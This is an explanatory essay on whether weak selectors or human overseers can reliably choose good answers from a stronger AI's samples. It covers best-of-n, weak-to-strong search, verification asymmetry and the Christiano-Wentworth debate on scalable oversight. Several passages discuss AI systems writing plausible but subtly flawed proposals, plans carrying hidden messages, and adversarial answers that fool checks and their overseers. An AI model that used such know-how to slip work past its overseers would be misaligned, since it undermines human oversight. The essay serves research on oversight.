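# Whether weak selectors only work when a strong model already produces good answers

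## How a weak model chooses among a strong model's answers

Language models often do better when they answer a question several times and a separate selector chooses which answer to keep. The generator is the model that produces the candidate answers. The selector, which many papers call a verifier, scores, accepts or ranks them. It can be a small model, a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is), a language model prompted to act as a judge, a suite of software tests, or a person. The method needs no retraining, and the selector can be far smaller than the generator.

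In this debate, a weak selector is one that cannot do the task as well as the generator, though it may still judge answers accurately. For example, the proof checker of Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, cannot write a proof but reliably separates valid proofs from invalid ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "weak" to describe reward models and judge models whose scores are noisy and inconsistent, unlike an oracle verifier, which always picks out the correct answer.

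A selector can only return answers that the generator wrote, which is why people disagree about how much a weak selector can achieve when the generator does not already produce good answers.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer y with H tokens is the product of these:

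$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{h-1})$$

Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the answer ends. Two samples for the same prompt can diverge at any token and reach different answers. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might answer 408 in 70% of its samples and give various wrong numbers in the rest.

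A selector needs this variety among the answers. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), every run gives the same text, and selection can't improve the result, as *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Ways of choosing

Reranking takes a list of finished answers, scores each one and puts the highest-scoring first. Best-of-n is reranking applied to n fresh samples from the generator. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a three-line algorithm: draw n answers independently, score each with the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Some papers, including *LEDOM* (2025), use both names for the same procedure.

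Rejection sampling draws and checks one answer at a time instead of ranking several. The system keeps the answer if it passes the check and otherwise draws again. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy "solve-to-completion" when it runs until a problem is solved. In the paper's example, the generator has to write a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its attempt compares only neighbouring numbers. It passes three tests but fails the fourth, where a 5 separates the two close numbers, 1 and 1.2, so the system discards the attempt and samples another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the check never errs, the system needs 1/p attempts on average.

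In guided search, the selector scores answers while they are still incomplete. A common version is beam search, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes as alternating between generating and scoring. The system holds a fixed number of partial answers, say four. The generator extends each with several possible next steps, say four again, which makes sixteen candidates. The selector scores all sixteen, the system keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. A step may be one line of a derivation. Tree search follows a less fixed order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as proposing a step, checking partial progress, branching, pruning and continuing. Weak-to-strong search, which uses small models to steer a large model's decoding, is also a form of guided search.

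In guided search, the selector has to score unfinished answers instead of complete ones. An unfinished answer's worth depends on how the generator would continue it, and a mistakenly low score can end a line of reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. The generator has to propose good next steps rather than produce a good whole answer in one go.

### Presence and recognition

Call an answer acceptable if it meets the true standard for the task, whether or not the selector can tell. Selecting among finished answers then depends on two conditions. Presence is the condition that the generator produces acceptable answers with usable probability. Recognition is the condition that the selector scores acceptable answers above the others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

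$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the same division before this formula appeared, in *Large Language Monkeys*. They called the two parts "coverage" and "precision" and held that a useful system needs both.

A weak model can reliably select a correct answer only if the strong model has produced one (presence) and the weak model can identify it (recognition). Suppose a woman has a box of forty keys, one of which opens a cottage two hundred miles away. If she must post a single key without testing it, the right key is present but she can't recognise it, so her chance of sending it is one in forty. Testing every key in the lock would give her perfect recognition, but she still couldn't open the door if the right key weren't in the box.

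Recognition can also be partial. If she remembers at home that the key was brass, and ten of the forty keys are brass, her chance of picking the right one rises from one in forty to one in ten. If she is wrong and the key was steel, her chance falls to zero, which is worse than guessing. A selector can mislead in the same way. An extreme form of this is overoptimization, in which harder selection by a flawed score makes the chosen answers worse.

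A software test suite can also fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If the suite for the number-comparing function lacked its fourth test, the faulty attempt would pass. The system would then stop sampling, even though the generator may well have produced a correct function in its next few samples.

### How often an acceptable answer turns up

Let p be the total probability that the generator gives to acceptable answers for one particular problem. A single sample misses with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is acceptable is

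$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a generator produces an acceptable answer with probability p = 0.01, the chance that all n = 100 samples miss is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the batch contains an acceptable answer 63% of the time. For a second generator with p = 0.000001, that figure is 0.01%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives an upper bound of n times p on the chance of at least one acceptable answer, so a hundred samples can raise a tiny probability at most a hundredfold. The second generator would need about a million samples to reach 63% and about three million to reach 95%, while the first would need about three hundred to reach 95%.

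These figures give only the chance that the batch contains a good answer. A selector that picks at random returns a good answer with probability p, however many samples there are. In the first example, the batch contains a good answer 63% of the time, but a random pick is good only 1% of the time. The extra ninety-nine samples therefore help only if the selector does better than chance at picking from a pool with about ninety-nine bad answers for each good one.

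The formula holds for one problem at a time, and Iyengar warns against using a benchmark average for p because the results are too optimistic. Suppose the generator solves one problem in 20% of its samples and never solves another. The average is 10%, so the formula would predict a 99.5% success rate with fifty samples. But the system finds a correct answer to the first problem almost every time and never finds one to the second, so the true rate is about 50%.

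Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct. It is the best accuracy any selector could reach on those samples. Coverage always refers to a fixed number of samples because, as Brown and colleagues observe, a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Without a limit, a correct answer is nearly always present, so presence alone is uninformative. "Usable" in the definition therefore means that p is large enough that a practical number of samples, n, is likely to include a correct answer.

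Theory papers use "coverage" for a related quantity, how much probability the generator gives to good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this quantity both necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-n to succeed. Huang and colleagues measure it by a coefficient that compares the generator's distribution π with the distribution π* that one would like to draw from:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

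If π* is the generator's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers, the ratio is 1/p for every acceptable answer, so C = 1/p. The two generators above have coefficients of 100 and 1,000,000, and a larger coefficient means worse coverage.

Huang and colleagues also account for the selector's error, ε², which is the average squared error of its scores over the generator's answers. They prove that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the expected quality falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). So "sufficient" assumes a good selector. The two conditions multiply in this bound, as they do in Iyengar's formula, and the same scoring error can reduce quality more when good answers are rare.

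### Two meanings of the generator-verifier gap

Discussions of weak selectors lean heavily on a "generator-verifier gap" or "generation-verification gap", and the literature uses the phrase for two different things.

In its older and looser meaning, the gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital when asked. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses this example and argues that the single term covers several distinct phenomena. With facts, the gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. With computation, it goes back to the distinction between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists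 believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. With matters of taste, a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is good without being able to write prose like it.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet would take years, though anyone can propose one in a sentence. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make a laborious check quick, but there is no answer key for a problem that nobody has solved.

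The gap between judging and producing answers is usually measured within one model, but a weak selector is a smaller model judging a larger one's answers. Even if the larger model judges answers better than it writes them, the smaller model may not be able to judge them well. Song and colleagues' definition covers this case because it lets the generator and verifier differ. It measures how much average quality rises when the verifier's scores filter or reweight the generator's answers. They note that average quality rises if the weights merely correlate positively with true quality across the generator's answers to each problem. This guarantee covers reweighting but not picking the single top-scoring answer from a large pool, where the result depends on the few answers with extreme scores.

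Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the other meaning, defining the generation-verification gap as coverage minus accuracy after selection. This is the share of problems for which the generator produced a correct answer but the selector chose a wrong one. "Selection shortfall" is a clearer name.

Suppose that single samples are right 30% of the time, coverage over ten samples is 80%, and best-of-10 reaches 50%. Selection has gained 20 points over single samples, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls a positive gap. The selection shortfall, which is coverage minus best-of-10 accuracy, is 30 points. The gain and the shortfall add up to 50 points. The generator and the number of samples fix this total, so a better selector raises the gain and lowers the shortfall by the same amount. A large gap therefore indicates good selection in that paper, but poor selection in a paper that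 uses "gap" to mean the shortfall.

### People as weak selectors

People already choose among the outputs of AI systems, but they are slow, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe human judgment as costly, noisy and hard to scale even for present tasks. Choosing is harder on superhuman tasks, meaning those whose best answers the available human judges cannot reliably assess without help. On such tasks, people would be the weak selector and the AI system the strong generator.

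*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists human raters, along with reward models and judge models, among the checks that fail under enough optimization pressure. It concludes that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. That limit can still be high, because a judge can be much better at evaluating answers than at producing them, as the proof checker is. It is hard to know how high the limit is for people judging work they could not do themselves.

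Suppose a system more capable than its overseers submits ten research plans and a committee must approve one. Presence requires that at least one plan is sound, and recognition requires that the committee ranks a sound plan above those that merely look sound. The system's capability is a reason to expect presence, though it doesn't guarantee it on the hardest problems. It doesn't ensure recognition and may make it harder. Song and colleagues remark that when a generator is almost always right, its remaining errors are likely to be subtle, and catching them may take a very strong verifier.

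## The view that good answers are already there to be found

Optimists about weak selectors accept that a selector can only return what the generator wrote. But they think a strong model already has the ability the task requires, so good answers are among its samples or close to them. They also think recognising a good answer takes much less skill than writing one. If both claims are true, a small model or a person can get a lot out of a far stronger system.

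### Drawing out what a strong model already knows

The claim about ability draws heavily on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued there that a model pretrained on enough text should already have good internal representations of the tasks its supervisors care about. If it can write complicated code, for example, it should also represent whether that code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor would then only have to elicit, or draw out, what the strong model has already learned.

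To test this, they let small models stand in for people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task (fine-tuning means training an existing model further) and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

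$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. If the large model only reproduced the small model's labels, including the errors, its PGR would be zero.

On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%, which brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Recovery was much poorer on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, and no method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues also warned that the pretraining data contained a great deal of human-level work, which may have made human-level ability easier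 to draw out than superhuman ability would be.

These results support the optimists' view of what strong models know, but they come from fine-tuning rather than selection. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so it can raise p, the probability of an acceptable answer. Best-of-n doesn't change p, so it can't use an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. The language tasks also had only two possible answers, one of which was always correct, so they provide little evidence about how often an unmodified model's samples include a sound proof or plan.

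*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes a method between fine-tuning and selection. A small model, already tuned to human preferences, writes the first k tokens of the answer, and a large untuned model writes the rest. The method uses this design because the large model readily produces a well-behaved answer once it has a well-behaved opening. Its good answers may be uncommon when it writes the opening itself, but likely after a good first sentence or two. Because the small model writes the opening, this method can produce answers that the large model would hardly ever have begun.

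### Weak-to-strong search

The optimists' main exhibit for selection proper comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*. They left the large model as it was and steered it with two small ones: a model tuned to human preferences, π\*, and the same model before that tuning, π_ref. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is

$$\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

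Subtracting the untuned small model's log-probability from the tuned one's removes what the two models have in common, such as the high probability both give to ordinary phrasing, and leaves what the tuning changed. Suppose the tuned model gives one summary a log-probability of −40 and the untuned model gives it −46. The summary scores 6. A blander summary, at −30 and −31, scores only 1, although the tuned model gives it a much higher probability.

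There is a mathematical reason to treat this difference as a reward. Preference tuning usually aims for the highest average reward r, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the original model (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The exact solution to that problem multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

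$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log difference ranks answers in the same order as the reward. The versions of a small model from before and after tuning can therefore serve together as a reward model, without training another one. The equality is exact only for perfectly tuned models and approximate for real ones.

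The score also works on unfinished answers, as guided search requires. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the difference accumulates as the text grows. Zhou and colleagues show that the running total for a partial answer tracks its value, meaning the expected reward if the tuned small model finished it. In practice the large model finishes the answer, so the running total is only an approximate guide to how good the finished answer will be.

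Their search procedure, chunk-level beam search, keeps W partial answers at a time. It samples K continuations of L tokens for each from the large model, then keeps the W extended answers that the small pair scores highest. Once all of them are complete, it returns the one with the top score. In the first experiments W and K were both 4 and L was 5, so the small pair scored the candidates after every five tokens. With W = 1 and no limit on L, the procedure becomes best-of-n, with K as the number of samples. Every token still comes from the large model's distribution, which keeps the result fairly close to what that model would normally write. The small models score only the text, so the large model can have a different vocabulary or be available only through a commercial interface that hides its probabilities.

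Zhou and colleagues began with GPT-2, a 2019 model of 124 million parameters, as the small pair. They tuned it to write positive film reviews and to summarise Reddit posts, then used it to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. A separate "gold" reward model, which had also generated the training preferences, scored the results. On summaries, chunk-level beam search beat the other ways of using the same small pair by wide margins. Most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, but steering still improved them, nearly to the level that direct fine-tuning achieved. On film reviews, a rival method that adjusts the large model's token probabilities did slightly better.

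The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied instructions on which gpt-4-turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Steering with off-the-shelf pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, such as zephyr-7b-beta and its untuned version, raised this rate for Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model behind a commercial interface, the rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small tuned models won only about 10% of comparisons when answering on their own.

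So a selector can be much worse than the generator at writing answers and still rank the generator's text usefully by style and preference. The gains are modest and depended on choosing during generation. Best-of-n with the same small pair and the same amount of sampling improved little or not at all on the strong models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to chunk-level beam search dropping poor continuations early and spending its remaining samples on better ones.

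The small models could assess the answers in all of these tasks. Preference tuning teaches tone, clarity and helpfulness, and a 7-billion-parameter model can learn a fair amount about them. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method would help on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics or programming.

### What came after

Later researchers changed parts of this method. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes chunk-level beam search with an ordinary reward model in place of the small pair. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, kept the small pair but replaced beam search with Monte Carlo tree search. Their system grows a tree of partial answers. In each round it picks a promising branch, samples several continuations from the large model, scores them with the small pair, and passes the best score back up the branch. Unlike beam search, which drops partial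 answers permanently, it can return to a branch it left earlier. It also explores more widely where the large model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

To test instruction-following, they steered eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Llama-3.2-1B before and after instruction tuning as the small pair. Two reward models graded the answers. The table gives the average grades from the one trained on the same collection of conversations that supplied the test prompts. Higher is better, and the tuned small model's own answers score 0.64.

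| Generator | Unaided | Best-of-n | Chunk-level beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Tulu-2-7B | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.73 | 0.72 |
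| Tulu-2-7B-DPO | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Tree search improved all eight generators here under both reward models. These include models much stronger than the small one, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the central finding of weak-to-strong search also holds for newer models. Chunk-level beam search was less consistent, giving the best result for two generators but making three worse than no steering. All of these results are reward-model scores, which measure how well the answers fit a model of human preferences, not whether they are correct.

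Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter selector to estimate the chance that an unfinished solution to a competition mathematics problem will end in the right answer. They took partial solutions from models of several sizes, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each one, and checked the final answers against the known ones. This produced 2.5 million labelled examples. During search, the selector compares alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens. At the end, the method adds up the scores of the finished solutions that reach each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

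On four high-school competitions, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 56.4% with this selector and 50.5% when the system took the most common answer among the same number of unguided solutions. A 14-billion-parameter generator averaged 61.0% with the selector and 59.6% with the most common answer, though on one of the four competitions the selector lowered its score by more than seven points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as the generators solves 19.4% of these problems in a single attempt.

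A small selector can therefore help on problems with right answers, even when a generator of its size would fail at most of them. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with an answer key to about 45,000 problems, an advantage the preference-tuned pairs lacked. They also dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 attempts had failed. Some of those questions were faulty. The rest were too hard for the small model that finished the solutions, so the selector had no successes to learn from.

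### Judging as the easier task

The other half of the optimistic case is that judging an answer takes less ability than producing one. Christiano (2022) puts this most broadly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky holds that people could not check an AI system's contributions to alignment research, the study of how to make such systems do what people intend. Christiano calls this view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

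He offers this as a lesson of experience and doesn't argue for it at length, but supporting cases are easy to find. A customer can measure how fast a chip runs without being able to design one. A physicist who could never have invented general relativity can check its predictions against the orbit of Mercury. A middling researcher often sees that a colleague's idea is important. In each case the judge has help that a small model reading a finished answer once does not have, such as a working device, a body of data or a colleague who will explain the idea.

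Christiano's position is also more limited than that one sentence suggests. In the same essay he agrees with Yudkowsky that probably no reward function is safe for an arbitrarily intelligent system to optimise as hard as it can. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function becomes smarter along with the system. His claim compares judging with producing, and it doesn't commit him to the view that a fixed weak selector will always be good enough.

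Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, argues from the example of software bugs. People are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but if a language model points to a particular line and gives an input on which it fails, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Leike thinks that evaluating is generally easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they could not build. He grants exceptions, mostly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption. Similarly, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine.

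He argues that alignment research is not among the exceptions. If a good idea were as hard to evaluate as to produce, the person who had it could not convince anyone else, and every researcher would have to discover it independently, which is not how research fields work. This is a good reason to think experts can judge other experts' work. It is weaker support for selectors with much less expertise than the generator, because the colleagues who accept a new idea usually have comparable training.

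Leike's remedy for that weakness is to give the judge an assistant. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, people who read model-written critiques of a summary found more of its flaws than people who worked alone, though he describes the effect as fairly subtle. With a good enough assistant, a person could evaluate a whole program that neither could evaluate alone. He acknowledges that, in the bug example, a programmer who confirms five reported bugs learns nothing about a sixth that the assistant missed. He also acknowledges that an AI system would have an incentive to write research proposals that look good but contain flaws people would struggle to find. He considers knowing when to trust the assistant one of the core open problems.

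Wei turns the asymmetry between solving and checking into a prediction, which he calls the verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He attaches five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
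- The result of the check follows true quality closely.
- The check ranks solutions by degree and doesn't just pass or fail them.

The law concerns training, but a check that meets these conditions would also make an excellent selector. Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, works much like best-of-n. It proposes many candidate solutions to a single problem and keeps the ones that score best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A short program can measure any proposed packing exactly, even though it could not generate one.

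The small pair in weak-to-strong search meets only some of these conditions. It is fast, can score many answers at once, and ranks them by degree. But people disagree about what makes an answer helpful, and the pair's score matches anyone's view of helpfulness only loosely. The mathematics selector does better on agreement because each problem has one right answer, but its score is still an estimate. Verifier's law is therefore a stronger argument for using test suites and proof checkers as selectors than for using small language models.

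Checking an answer can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for a particular selector. For example, a selector may be unable to check a proof even if checking takes a hundredth of the skill needed to write it. Wentworth, whose objections to the optimistic view go further, suspects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that checking solutions is generally easy.

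### Why the dependence might be harmless

Supporters of this view can agree with critics that these methods presuppose what they are meant to deliver, since the generator must already be producing good answers. For AlpacaEval, Zhou and colleagues switched from plain pretrained models to instruction-tuned ones, partly because the models "must be proficient at following instructions before steering". They aimed to spare people from having to tune a large model, and never claimed that a small model could supply abilities the large one lacked. A selector can be useful for that purpose even though it depends on the generator.

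A weak selector's dependence on a strong generator would matter if good candidates were scarce, but optimists expect capable models to make them plentiful. Developers are already working to improve generators for commercial reasons. Christiano argues that constant training on impressive-looking work will select for systems that do such work. He also expects AI systems to propose ideas, spot problems in them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. If a new generator raises the probability that each sample is acceptable from 0.001 to 0.1, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one acceptable answer falls from about 3,000 to 29. The selector doesn't have to improve for this to happen, though it still has to find a good answer among the 29.

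The results from Ding and colleagues fit this reply. Their eight generators form four pairs, each with a plainer model and a version given further instruction or preference tuning. Across both reward models, best-of-n and chunk-level beam search lowered the grade in 8 of 16 comparisons for the plainer models, but in only 2 of 16 for the further-tuned ones. The same two small models selected the answers throughout, so selection was more dependable when the generator was already good at the task. With plain Llama-3-8B, even tree search reached only −0.10, while the small tuned model scored 0.64 by itself, so a user would have done better using the small model alone.

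## The view that selection leaves the hard part undone

A sceptic can accept every result in favour of weak selectors and still doubt that they help with alignment researchers' biggest worry, how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. The sceptic has two separate arguments. The presence argument is that selection alone works only if the generator already does the task acceptably, which is what oversight was meant to secure. The recognition argument is that a judge who can't tell good answers from subtly bad ones gains nothing from having more answers to choose from, even if many are good.

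### Assuming what oversight was meant to secure

Selection depends on the generator's competence because the generator writes every candidate. This hardly matters to a company that wants a more helpful assistant, because it can see that the assistant usually answers well. But a more capable system needs oversight because its overseers don't know whether its work is acceptable. Training may have given it a goal that its developers did not intend, or a mistaken assumption that affects everything it writes on a subject. Choosing among its answers helps only if enough of them are free of the problem.

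A newspaper editor who can only choose among one reporter's drafts has the same difficulty. Having ten drafts helps if the reporter sometimes gets the story right, but not if the reporter's only source is lying, because every draft will repeat the lie.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove a fault that they all share. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that some flaw spoils all of a generator's plans on a topic, and that otherwise half of its plans are sound. The chance that ten plans include a sound one is about 90%, and with ten thousand plans it is still about 90%. Oversight exists to deal with the other 10% of cases, where every plan has the flaw.

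*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* applies similar reasoning to having AI systems do alignment research. If the AI doing the research is smarter than its overseers, and they don't yet know how to align AI, they can't trust that its work is good. The essay's author guesses that the plan, carried out as its supporters typically describe it, has a more than 50% chance of killing us.

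The presence argument is much weaker when the selector is reliable. Even if a generator is right only 1% of the time, a perfect check can dependably find a correct answer among a few hundred samples. The charge of assuming the conclusion is fair when acceptable answers are absent, or so rare that no practical number of samples would include one.

Even then, a lack of good answers need not be dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways in which AI-run alignment research could fail. If the researchers find no way to align the next system, they at least know that they have failed. If they wrongly believe they have found one, they may confidently deploy a dangerous system. Best-of-n always returns its top-scoring answer, even when every candidate is bad, so someone still has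 to judge whether that answer is good enough. The harm from a lack of good answers therefore depends on whether people recognise that the answers they have are bad.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth disputes the optimists' premise that judging takes less skill than producing. He traces the intuition to people who have spent a lot of time on P and NP and are used to problems such as solving equations or guessing a password, where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He writes that such examples support only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

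He uses halting as an example of the opposite case. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single instruction to print a word will do, but no procedure can correctly verify for every program whether it halts.

Readers objected that the comparison is uneven, because the writer has to produce only one program and can choose an easy one, while the verifier must handle any program. The matching task for the writer would be to produce every program that halts, which is also impossible. One reader offered an example that avoids this problem. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment, but someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and factoring large numbers is very hard.

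In both examples, the writer can make the answer easier to check by including evidence. The writer can give the two primes along with their product. For halting, the newsletter Computer Things notes that if the writer adds "it halts in N steps", the verifier can run the program for N steps to check. A strong generator could likewise attach evidence to its answers.

Such evidence is harder to supply for the claim that nothing is wrong. Another reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden, world-ending message. Anyone who finds such a message can prove it is there by pointing to it, but if the plan has none, there is nothing to point to. Asking whether a plan is free of such messages resembles the problems in co-NP, a class from complexity theory in which every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check but a "yes" answer may not. People would often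 want such assurance about an advanced system's work, for instance that a program has no security holes or that a research plan has no fatal flaw.

Delegation is uneven in much the same way as Wentworth's example. As a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* notes, people can stay within what they understand when they generate something themselves, but they don't control how others do it. Likewise, a weak selector has to judge whatever the strong model writes.

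### Asking for an answer that is easy to check

Christiano replied that Wentworth's example depends on borderline cases. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches. Deciding whether someone else's pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. But the judge doesn't have to decide, because he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one, the judge can say "try again".

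Engineers already restrict inputs that are hard to check. One reader noted that it is hard to verify that HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless. Most websites therefore don't accept HTML from their users and offer a simpler format or a visual editor, which makes harmful content much easier to rule out.

Under Christiano's rule, the judge accepts only clear cases, so the generator must produce sound answers that are also easy to check, and do so often enough. If one proposal in 10 is sound and the judge can confirm one in 100 of those, then only one proposal in 1,000 is both sound and checkable. The judge then needs about 1,000 attempts on average, instead of the 10 it would need if it could confirm every sound proposal. If no sound proposal is easy to check, the judge rejects them all, which is safe but produces no answer.

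The sand example also makes the rule look easier to follow than it may be elsewhere. Doubling the height of the pile removes the doubt, though it takes eight times as much sand to keep the same shape. A mathematician can likewise remove doubt about a proof by doing the extra work of writing out every step. It is less clear what anyone could add to a forecast of how a new AI system will behave to make it clearly sound.

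The rule also fails when a bad answer looks clear. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that a reviewer can send back work he is unsure about, so the risk is that he overlooks a problem and confidently approves the work. This reader thought a good reviewer would rarely make such mistakes, though bugs do slip through.

Sceptics in the discussion of the halting example thought such mistakes would be common if an adversary searched for answers that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. They added that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. In his view, delegating work to AI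 requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Like Leike, he thought confirming a flaw is far easier than finding it. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. As Leike acknowledged, the helper may still have missed other flaws.

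The two sides also disagreed about what the lack of examples of flaws that people can't recognise even after an explanation meant. Sceptics thought it meant very little, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano thought researchers could test the matter by looking for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred. If examples became scarce as the time increased, that would favour the optimists. Claimed flaws can be checked in software, where someone who says they have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the program.

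Wentworth believes that unnoticed flaws are normal even without an adversary. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he imagines picking a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, and researching it in depth. He expects that it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these defects, manufacturers have little incentive to remove them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to usually go wrong for the same reason, though he gives a significant probability to delegating most of it successfully.

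One reader had the opposite experience. When he researched popular products, he mostly found clever features he had not known about. For most purchases, buyers also need only be able to tell that the product works. Wentworth's argument is stronger where a single unnoticed defect could be catastrophic, as in a plan for controlling a very capable AI system.

### How many persuasive proposals are wrong

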